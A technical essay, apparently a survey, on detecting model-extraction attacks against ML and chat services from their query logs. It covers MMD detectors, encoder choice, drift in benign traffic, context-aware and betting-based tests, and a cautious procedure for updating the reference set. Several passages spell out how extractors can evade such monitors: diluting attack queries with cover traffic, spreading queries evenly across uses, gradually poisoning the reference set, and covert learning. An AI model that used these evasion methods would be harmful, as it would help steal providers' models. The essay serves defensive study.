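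From these two findings, we can predict which attackers a detector will stop. An attacker with unsuitable data is easy to detect, and blocking them removes most of what they could have gained. One with plenty of suitable images is hard to detect, but *Beyond Labeling Oracles* points out that the target model then only labels those images, and there may be cheaper ways to get labels. This is some reassurance for the owner of an image classifier but little for the owner of a chat model, because the attacker lacks the answers that a chat model provides.

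Atli and colleagues conclude that providers should look further into watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner recognise a stolen copy. *MISLEADER* (2025) instead uses ensembles of distilled models to make the service harder to copy. Neither approach has to decide where a query came from.

### Changing the encoder and keeping the log

A public encoder removes the first dependence because the defender supplies no training data for it, but the choice of encoder still matters. Liu and colleagues ran their MMD detector with five public text encoders on all fourteen pairings of attack and honest queries. The table shows the percentages of windows flagged and the balanced accuracy.

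| Encoder | Benign windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.3 | 52.0 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 (default) | 0.3 | 60.9 | 91.4 | 95.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.3 | 64.4 | 100 | 96.3 |
| e5-small-v2 | 1.7 | 71.0 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.6 | 72.1 | 98.1 | 96.7 |

Balanced accuracy understates the differences between encoders because it averages the detection rate over five attacker fractions, and at 25 percent and above every encoder catches nearly everything. A gap of 20 points at the 5 percent fraction therefore shrinks to four points in the average detection rate and two in balanced accuracy. The 5 percent column matters most to a provider who pools many accounts, and the default encoder is second worst there.

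The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the default encoder's average at the 5 percent fraction had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three random splits of the data. The false alarm rates are less certain, because 0.3 and 1.7 percent are 2 and 12 alarms in 700 windows. Some of e5-small's lead may come from a threshold that is slightly too loose.

A defender can measure each candidate encoder's false alarm rate on a benign log, but needs attack queries to compare how well the encoders detect attacks. The third dependence therefore also applies to choosing between designs. A provider can produce test attacks by running published extraction methods against its own model, but this risks picking the encoder that is best at detecting those particular methods.

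Older detectors show how well detection works without benign reference data from the service itself. Liu and colleagues adapted several of them to text and also ran them under their original decision rules, as far as the rules could be carried over. PRADA flagged 51.6 percent of benign query streams and 49.0 percent of attack streams, so its alarm did not distinguish attacks from benign use. In its original tests on images, it had caught every attack, with false alarms on at most 0.6 percent of benign streams. SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of benign accounts and 15.0 percent of attackers. CAP's coverage measure flagged 1.9 percent of benign traffic and 21.4 percent of attacks.

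These versions of SEAT and CAP are not full reproductions, because SEAT's image encoder can't process text and CAP normally distorts answers instead of raising alarms. The results do show that a detection rule can depend on an unstated assumption about benign queries. PRADA's rule, for example, is based on the assumption that distances between an honest client's queries follow a normal distribution, which may not hold for text from real clients. SEAT caught far more attacks after Liu and colleagues calibrated it on benign text.

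### Source or purpose

Two of the image studies each used a second collection of handwritten digits to test a detector on an MNIST classifier. Mei and colleagues used USPS digits to represent honest customers with slightly unusual handwriting samples. Xie and colleagues used EMNIST digits to represent an attacker's queries, and SAME distinguished them from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 99.4. Both collections show the same ten digits, so the autoencoder presumably picked up small differences in how they were scanned, centred and scaled. An honest customer, such as a bank sending digits from its own scanner, could look just as suspicious.

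In all but one of Liu and colleagues' pairings, attack queries and honest queries come from different datasets. The honest queries used to measure false alarms are a held-out fifth of the dataset that supplies the reference set. A program that could tell datasets apart but could not recognise extraction would therefore get the same 0.3 percent false alarm rate and 100 percent detection rate. The exception is Model Leeching, where attack and honest queries share a source, but the template probably gives the attack queries away.

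The detector's only input is text, so its output can't depend on who sent a query or why. When the reference set held film reviews, the detector flagged every window made up of Wikipedia text. A publisher using the same service to check the tone of encyclopedia articles would also be flagged every time.

The sensitivity that helps the detector catch attacks can also cause false alarms. The detector flagged about half of the windows in which 5 percent of the queries were Wikipedia text and the rest were film-review sentences, even though the average features of such a window lie only a twentieth of the way from those of the film reviews to those of the Wikipedia text. An honest customer whose queries differed from the log by the same distance would also set off the alarm about half the time.

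An experiment that separates source from purpose has to vary them independently:

1. Choose two sources of honest queries, A and B, that suit the same service, such as the logs of two groups of customers. Match them for language, length and format.
2. Build the reference set and the threshold from part of A. Hold back whole customers, since random queries from a customer already in the reference set make the test too easy.
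3. Build honest windows from the held-back customers of A and from B.
4. Let an extraction method choose its queries from the unused part of A, and again from B. A method that selects its queries from a pool, as MeaeQ does, suits this step.
5. Train a copy on the answers to each set of extraction queries. If the copy is poor, the windows don't represent a real attack.
6. Compare the share of windows that the detector flags in the four groups.

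| Windows | If the detector recognises source | If it recognises purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, from A | Few alarms | Few alarms |
| Honest, from B | Many alarms | Few alarms |
| Extraction, from A | Few alarms | Many alarms |
| Extraction, from B | Many alarms | Many alarms |

Most published tests cover only the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same result. The second row shows how a detector would treat honest newcomers. Testing it requires many independent customers, because even if a detector flags none of 300, we can be 95 percent confident only that it flags fewer than 1 percent of such customers.

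Liu and colleagues released their code, and their datasets already allow a rough version of this test. A tester could use the film-review sentences of SST-2 as the log and the full film reviews of IMDB as an honest new customer's queries. A customer might well send either to a sentiment classifier, and they differ in length, as real customers' queries do. The detector picks up such small differences at a window of 1,500 that it would probably flag nearly all of the IMDB windows.

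In the third row, if the extractor draws its queries from A at random, no detector can flag them at a rate above its false alarm rate. Extraction can be detected only from how the queries were selected, for instance from an unusually even spread over topics. A detector that did well in this row would have found such a pattern, which would be much stronger evidence than any of the current figures.

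### Limits on defences that only observe queries

*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of near-duplicate detectors. The bounds depend on the feature extractor and the false alarm rate. The paper considers attackers searching for adversarial examples. Attackers have more freedom in extraction, so the bounds are unlikely to be higher for it.

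A broader result comes from cryptography. Khilar's bound covers attackers whose queries have the same distribution as those of some honest group. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, show that for certain models an attacker can choose queries with care and still hide the choice. They consider a learner who may ask for a function's value at any input, while an eavesdropper sees every question and answer. A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy two conditions:

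- With high probability, the learner ends up with a model nearly as accurate as the best one in the class under consideration.
- An efficient program that has only random examples of the function, and does not know which class the learner is considering, can produce questions and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real ones.

The second condition means the observer learns nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. Covert learning is therefore of interest for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen ones. The learner benefits from choosing its inputs, which look random to the observer.

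Canetti and Karchmer prove that such algorithms exist for functions that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and polynomial size means that the number of questions in the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise takes nearly exponential time, which is widely believed but unproved. In that problem, one is told whether the sums of many random subsets of secret bits are even or odd, with some of the answers wrong, and has to recover the bits. Canetti and Karchmer point out that extraction monitors are eavesdroppers of this kind.

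*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves a limit on observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients before they have reverse-engineered the model. If the assumption about parity with noise holds, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute.

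More data would not help a defender in this setting. An encoder followed by MMD is an efficient computation on the queries, so the theorem applies to it regardless of the size of the benign log or the quality of the encoder. Keeping the detector secret would not help either, because the attack fixes its queries in advance without using any knowledge of the defence.

The services described so far do not come close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. In Canetti and Karchmer's theorem, the inputs are strings of bits, and the disguised queries look like uniformly random strings. These queries can get past the monitor only if it accepts clients who send such strings, and the provider of an image classifier can reject random pixels without turning away real customers. The 2023 paper extends the attack to some other distributions in which the bits are independent, but only for functions that depend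 on very few of them. The pixels of a photograph and the words of a prompt are not independent. A model that takes a list of yes-or-no answers, such as a simple medical risk score, comes closer to the theorem's conditions.

The theorem therefore rules out a general proof that query monitoring works, but a particular monitor might still work on images or text. The theorem also covers only evidence in the queries themselves. Payment records, network addresses and the timing of requests could still expose an attacker who disguised every query perfectly.

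## Keeping the detector valid as benign traffic changes

A benign reference set describes traffic from the weeks when the provider collected it, but chatbot use changes from day to day. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June Economic Index that about 35 percent of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April.

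Benign traffic also changes more slowly, in addition to these cycles. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, partly because students in some countries were on holiday and partly because many casual users had just signed up. Among API customers, sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so mainly the mix of tasks changed.

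Studies of ChatGPT logs find similar changes. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that topic prevalence changes substantially over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, finds that writing and technical help dominated non-work use early on, while practical guidance and information seeking grew later. None of these studies measured embeddings, so estimating how far such changes would move a detector's scores requires a small model.

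### Honest clients differ without any drift

Suppose that a service has $K$ uses, such as translation, coding and recipes. Two queries from the same use have an average kernel value of $w$, and two from different uses have an average of $b$. If use $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the window and $q_i$ of the reference set, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=(w-b)\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2.$$

The similarity $b$ that all pairs share cancels out of the formula because the differences $p_i-q_i$ add up to zero, leaving only the extra similarity of same-use pairs.

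Now let all $K$ uses be equally common in the reference set, and take an honest client who has only one of them. The client's share differs from the reference by $1-1/K$ for that use and by $1/K$ for each of the others. The squares add up to $1-1/K$, so the client scores

$$\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)(w-b).$$

With $K=10$, $w=0.6$ and $b=0.3$, this is 0.27. The same formula gives the scores of other clients, where the "eleventh use" stands for extraction queries unlike anything in the reference set:

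| Window | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| Honest client with one use | 0.27 |
| Honest client with two uses in equal parts | 0.12 |
| Honest client with five uses in equal parts | 0.03 |
| Extraction account that sends only the eleventh use | 0.33 |
| Extraction account that covers all ten known uses evenly | 0 |
| Ordinary mix of traffic with 5 percent from the eleventh use | 0.0008 |

The honest specialist scores over 300 times as high as the window with a 5 percent attacker fraction, and nearly as high as an account that only sends extraction queries. The extraction account that covers every use looks more normal than any specialist. The values of $w$ and $b$ are invented, but they affect all rows equally, so the ratios hold for any encoder that separates the uses evenly.

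A threshold for single accounts must come from whole real accounts. Random draws from a pool of benign queries contain all ten uses in nearly equal parts. Benign-against-benign calibration on such draws would set the threshold for a window of 1,500 queries at a few ten-thousandths, and every specialist would exceed it by a factor of several hundred. If more than one honest account in twenty is a specialist, the 95th percentile over whole accounts will be about 0.27. That threshold lets specialists pass but leaves little room to detect extraction, since an extraction account that made a tenth of its queries ordinary would score 0.267 and also pass.

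Pooled windows need the same care, because accounts send queries in bunches. If 100 specialists each contribute 15 queries to a window of 1,500, about 0.9 percent of the query pairs come from the same account and have similarity $w$. That raises the expected score by 0.0025, three times as much as the 5 percent attacker does. The increase is smaller than the attacker's only if accounts send no more than about five queries each per window. Liu and colleagues measured their false alarm rate of 0.3 percent on windows drawn at random from benign datasets, which lack this bunching, so it is weak evidence of the rate on windows of consecutive live traffic.

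### Four changes and how they show in the scores

A rise in scores can come from a shift in traffic across the whole service, one client starting a new use, new clients, or a new version of the encoder, and each cause leaves a different pattern.

| Change | Scores of single accounts | Score of pooled traffic | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole service's traffic shifts | Many move a little in the same period | Rises | Compare recent queries from trusted accounts with the reference set |
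| One client changes its use | One moves, or none | Hardly moves | Compare the client with its own past |
| A new client arrives | Missing or erratic at first | Moves only if many arrive together | Look at the account's age |
| The encoder or protected model changes | All jump at the same moment | Jumps | Embed a fixed set of queries again and compare the vectors |

Suppose that five of the ten uses in the model are personal and that their combined share rises from 35 percent on weekdays to 50 percent at weekends. Each personal use gains three points and each of the others loses three, so weekend traffic across the whole service scores 0.0027 against a weekday reference set, three times as much as the 5 percent attacker produces. A reference set that covers the whole week doesn't solve the problem, because weekend traffic would still score 0.0014 against it and weekday traffic 0.0002. A provider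 could raise the threshold until weekend traffic passes, but then the attacker would pass every day.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that the diversity of their topics increased steadily, and markedly after the release of GPT-4o. In the model, a client's score falls from 0.27 to 0.12 when it goes from one use to two. An MMD detector therefore rates a client as more normal as its use broadens, whereas B4B, which measures coverage, rates it as more suspicious.

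Compared with the whole service, a client who switches from one use to another scores 0.27 both before and after the change, and 0.12 when the window holds equal parts of both uses. This comparison can therefore miss a complete change of behaviour, such as when a customer sells the account. Comparing the client's window with its own past would give 0.6. But honest customers also finish projects and start new ones, so an alarm on this second score justifies checking the account's payment details and volume but is a poor reason to block it.

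A new client has sent few queries, so its window is short. Shorter windows produce noisier scores, so a threshold for 100 queries has to be about 15 times as high as one for 1,500. Pal and colleagues avoid the problem by not checking an account until it has sent 100 queries. Mei and colleagues fill a new account's window with random training images, which the account's own queries gradually replace. In an MMD detector, this padding would lower the score just as an attacker's cover queries do. With a window of 64, an account would get a sixteenth of its full-window score after 16 queries and a quarter after 32.

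Another option, which needs no padding, is for the provider to collect the first 100 queries of several thousand past accounts that turned out to be honest, score each set, and use those scores to set the threshold for new accounts. This also accounts for differences between new and established customers. In Anthropic's March data, personal use made up 44 percent of conversations for the newest users and 38 percent for people who had signed up a year earlier. In the model, this difference alone gives pooled traffic from new accounts a squared MMD of 0.0004 against a reference set from old ones, half of what a 5 percent attacker adds. Providers have good reason to pool new accounts because extraction campaigns open many of them.

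After an encoder update, the stored vectors in the reference set and the fresh vectors in the window come from different networks, so distances between them mean little. The reference set in the model has an average internal similarity of 0.33. If similarity across the two versions drops to 0.10, ordinary traffic scores 0.46, higher than any client in the table above. Even a drop to 0.32 gives a score of 0.02, about 24 times that of the 5 percent attacker. Small updates are more dangerous because a rise to 0.02 could be mistaken for drift, while a jump to 0.46 is obvious. A provider can catch both large and small updates by embedding the same few hundred queries every day and checking that the vectors change only by rounding errors.

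The remedy is to re-embed the reference set, which requires the original queries. A provider that keeps only embeddings has to start a new reference set after every update.

Detectors that use the protected model's own features must be updated with every new version of the model. ADD's class averages and covariances come from training images, so the provider can recompute them, along with the threshold, in an afternoon. The accounts' windows are harder to replace because they hold features from the old version. If the provider empties them, the detector loses every account's history at once, including the attackers'. Keeping each account's latest 64 images for a short time would avoid this, since the provider could recompute the windows from them. Liu and colleagues' detector doesn't need these updates, because its public text encoder stays the same when the protected model changes.

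### What the published detectors do about upkeep

| Detector | Reference set after launch | Proposed response to changing traffic | Test on traffic that changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarDetect | Codes of the training images | Retrain the VAE with samples from clients cleared after a false alarm | None |
| ADD | Fixed once training ends | Rely on features that tolerate new backgrounds and resolutions; the longer version also corrects for a general shift | None |
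| MMD on text | A log of benign queries | Rolling recalibration, drift monitoring and controlled updates | None |

VarDetect learns only from customers it has already wrongly flagged. Retraining also replaces the encoder, so each correction causes the problem with stored codes just described. ADD's fixed reference becomes outdated, but attackers cannot add anything to it. Mei and colleagues' tests with USPS digits and STL-10 photographs show some tolerance for honest clients whose queries differ from the training data, although no client's queries changed in kind during those tests.

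Liu and colleagues list temporal stability as a limitation of their work and recommend recalibrating on recent benign traffic. They did not try this, but they tested what happens when the new reference data include attack queries. They mixed extraction queries into the reference pool, recomputed the threshold, and ran the detector on all fourteen pairings of attack and honest queries. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged, from a single random split of the data.

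| Attack queries in the reference pool | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% | Windows with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 100 |

If 1 percent of the queries in the benign reference data are attack queries, the detector catches half as many of the windows in which 5 percent of queries are attack queries. If 5 percent of the reference queries are attack queries, it flags most honest windows and almost none of the windows with a 5 percent attack.

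The dilution law explains nearly every number in the table. If a share $c$ of the reference pool consists of attack queries, and a share $\rho$ of the window does, the two average feature lists differ only by the difference between the shares:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=(\rho-c)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a,P_b).$$

The detector flags at most 1.1 percent of windows when the window and the reference contain the same share of attack queries. It flags 57.4 to 62.7 percent when the shares differ by five points, and 90.0 to 93.9 percent when they differ by ten. MMD measures the distance between the window and the reference regardless of which one contains more attack queries, so the detector flags a clean window compared with a contaminated reference about as often as a contaminated window compared with a clean reference.

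A simple weekly update is dangerous. Suppose the provider replaces the reference set every Monday with the previous week's traffic, and an extraction campaign supplies a steady 5 percent of that traffic. The detector has one week to catch the campaign before it becomes part of normal traffic. When the campaign stops, the detector starts to flag honest customers. A patient attacker could avoid even the first week's risk by increasing the campaign's share by one percentage point a week, which produces a twenty-fifth of the signal of a sudden 5 percent.

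Leaving out windows that raised an alarm doesn't help much when the windows pool many accounts. Each window then contains about 5 percent attack queries, including the 40 percent of windows that raise no alarm. The provider has to remove whole accounts, which it can do only if it knows or suspects which ones belong to the campaign.

Updating the reference set slowly limits how fast extraction queries can accumulate in it. If the provider replaces a random tenth of the set every week, a campaign that steadily makes up 5 percent of traffic will account for 0.5 percent of the set after one week, 1 percent after two and 3.3 percent after ten. Slow updates also delay adjustment to benign changes. Five weeks after customers' habits shift, 59 percent of the shift still separates the reference set from live traffic, and the squared MMD is still 35 percent of its initial value.

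### Allowing for changes that are expected

A provider who knows that weekends differ from weekdays can compare weekend windows only with weekend queries. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, generalise this approach. Their user names a context that may change freely, such as the time of day, and the test looks only for differences that the context can't explain. They mention search engines, where a news story sets off a surge of similar queries, and note that operators commonly respond to such changes by making the detector less sensitive, which also hides the changes that matter. The test works as follows:

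1. Attach a context to every query in the window and the reference set. It can be a weekday, an hour, or the probabilities that the query belongs to each of several known groups.
2. Set aside some of the window's contexts, for example a quarter of them.
3. For each context set aside, compute an MMD in which a pair of queries counts only if both have contexts similar to it.
4. Average the results. Common contexts in the window have the most influence on the average.
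5. Train a classifier to estimate from the context alone how likely a query is to come from the window. Reassign the labels "window" and "reference" at random with these probabilities, and recompute the score. After many repetitions, the share of scores that exceed the real one is the p-value.

The fifth step replaces the usual label shuffling, which would spread weekend queries evenly over both groups. The real window has only weekend queries, so it would then look extreme regardless of their content.

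Cobb and Van Looveren sorted ImageNet photographs into six broad groups and trained a classifier to recognise the groups. They then drew windows only from images to which the classifier had assigned some of the six labels, which resembles traffic from a customer with few uses. The context-aware test, with the predicted label as context, kept the false alarm rate at its intended level. A simpler method, which picks matching reference images and runs the ordinary test on them, did not. The context-aware test was also better than ordinary MMD at detecting a real change in the content of one or two groups, and equally good when three or more had changed. ADD's class-by-class distances are a simpler form of the same idea.

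Text has no class labels, but Cobb and Van Looveren show that a clustering model can supply the groups. In *Context-aware drift detection on news articles*, a worked example from Seldon, the company behind the test's free software, an election increases the share of political articles, and that share can rise without triggering an alarm.

In the ten-use model, conditioning on the day of the week reduces the weekend's score to zero, and the attacker's 0.0008 stands out again. Conditioning on the use reduces the honest specialist's 0.27 to zero, but it is much riskier because the test then ignores any change in how often each use occurs. An extractor who sends 100,000 varied questions about one known subject would pass. Attackers can't exploit the day of the week this way. They can choose when to send their queries, but Sunday queries are still compared with other Sunday traffic.

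The test also needs reference queries for every context that occurs in the window. If a use is missing from the reference set, the comparison for its queries is undefined or depends on a few distant matches. The provider should count these queries separately and treat a sudden increase as a finding, since it may come from an attack or from a use that customers have just discovered.

### Checking continuously

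A detector that checks each account after every query has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) constructs a kernel test that a provider can check after every query without raising the risk of false alarms.

The test keeps a running total, called wealth, which starts at 1. In each round it takes one query $x_t$ from the reference and one query $y_t$ from the client, and updates the wealth:

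$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\big(1+\lambda_t\,[g_t(x_t)-g_t(y_t)]\big).$$

The function $g_t$ is the test's current estimate of where the two distributions differ most, with values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The bet $\lambda_t$ sets how much wealth is at stake. Both depend only on earlier rounds. If the client's queries have the same distribution as the reference, the difference in brackets averages zero, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. If the provider wants no more than one honest account in a thousand to trigger an alarm, however long it watches, it raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1,000.

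Suppose that the bracket is $+0.4$ in 60 percent of rounds and $-0.4$ in the rest, and that the bet is 0.5. Each round multiplies the wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, so it grows by about 2 percent a round on average. It reaches 20, the limit for $\alpha=0.05$, after about 150 rounds, and 1,000, the limit for $\alpha=0.001$, after about 340. Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of 50 takes a little more than twice as many queries.

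The test needs no preset window size, because its wealth rises quickly under obvious attacks and more slowly under subtle ones. The expected number of queries before an alarm grows roughly with one over the squared MMD, so an attacker who halves the attack fraction still quadruples the traffic the test needs. Computation grows with the square of the number of queries before an alarm, which could become a burden for honest accounts that never trigger one.

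A provider can also switch encoders between two rounds, learn a new $g_t$ from then on, and keep its accumulated wealth. The guarantee requires only that $g_t$ and $\lambda_t$ be chosen before the test uses the next pair, and that both queries in a pair go through the same encoder.

Specialised customers are a serious obstacle because the test is designed to detect any difference from the reference if it runs for long enough, and their queries differ from those of the whole service. It would flag every such customer, usually soon, without breaking its guarantee, which covers only clients who match the reference. The reference queries should therefore come from the client's own past or from similar customers. Drawing them from the same hour as the client's queries also helps, because a weekend or a tax deadline then affects both sides. Queries within one conversation resemble each other, which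 makes the next one predictable and the bet unfair. Taking one query per conversation reduces this problem.

Shekhar and Ramdas extend the test to distributions that change over time. They state that it keeps its false alarm rate as long as the average difference between the two streams vanishes in the long run. That condition looks too weak, because a difference that lasted a month and then disappeared would satisfy it, but the wealth could reach the alarm level during that month. The guarantee is safe to rely on only if both streams change together.

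### An update procedure

Drift monitoring and extraction detection use the same statistic, but a provider updates the reference set after benign drift and investigates or blocks the client after an attack. Someone therefore has to check what changed before the provider updates the reference set. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a comparison of drift detectors on image data, found that two-sample tests on the features of a pre-trained classifier detected shifts best. Another method in the paper, training a classifier to tell new data from old, is more useful for this check because it helped to characterise the shift and judge whether it was harmful. A provider can train such a classifier on recent and reference queries, then read the recent queries that it separates most confidently.

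A cautious update could then run like this:

1. Keep a seed set that never changes automatically. It should hold original queries from accounts that the provider trusts for reasons other than their queries, such as a signed contract and a known business.
2. Collect candidates as whole accounts. Leave out accounts under investigation, accounts that share payment details or addresses with them, and very new accounts. Limit how much any one customer can contribute.
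3. Hold the candidates back for a month or two, so that the provider can still remove accounts that it identifies as hostile in the meantime.
4. Compare the candidates with the seed set and the current reference set, and have an analyst read the queries that differ most.
5. Replace at most a tenth of the reference set, and sample weekdays, weekends and seasons in fixed proportions.
6. Recompute the thresholds on other whole accounts, separately for small, large and new ones.
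7. Plant known attacks. Mix queries from published extraction methods into recent benign windows at 5 and 10 percent, and measure the detection rate before and after the update.
8. Run the old and new versions side by side for a week before the new one takes over, and keep the old one.

When the encoder changes, the provider re-embeds the seed set, the reference set and the open windows, then repeats steps 6 to 8. Because of the month's delay in step 3, the reference set always lags behind live traffic. This doesn't cause problems with the weekend cycle, because last month's weekends resemble this month's. But after a product launch the reference set is out of date, and the provider will need a looser threshold or more analysts for some weeks.

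Several signs indicate that the upkeep is failing:

| Sign | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Alarms on trusted accounts rise over several weeks | The reference set is out of date |
| Alarms cluster on weekends, holidays or the first days of accounts | The calibration mixed situations that need separate thresholds |
| Detection of planted attacks falls after an update, while false alarms stay low | A small amount of attack traffic has entered the reference set |
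| The reference set moves steadily away from the seed set, and a few accounts cause most of the movement | Someone is feeding it gradually |
| All scores jump within minutes | The encoder has changed and the stored vectors have not |
| Alarms on honest traffic rise after the provider bans a group of accounts | The reference set contains those accounts' queries |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, detection halved when 1 percent of the reference pool was attack queries, but false alarms were no higher than with a clean pool, so a provider who tracked only false alarms would have missed the problem. Planted attacks reveal this kind of failure only if they resemble the real attack. If alarms rise after a ban, the provider should delete the banned accounts' queries from the reference set, or rebuild the set from the seed set if some of those queries can't be identified, and then recompute the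 thresholds.
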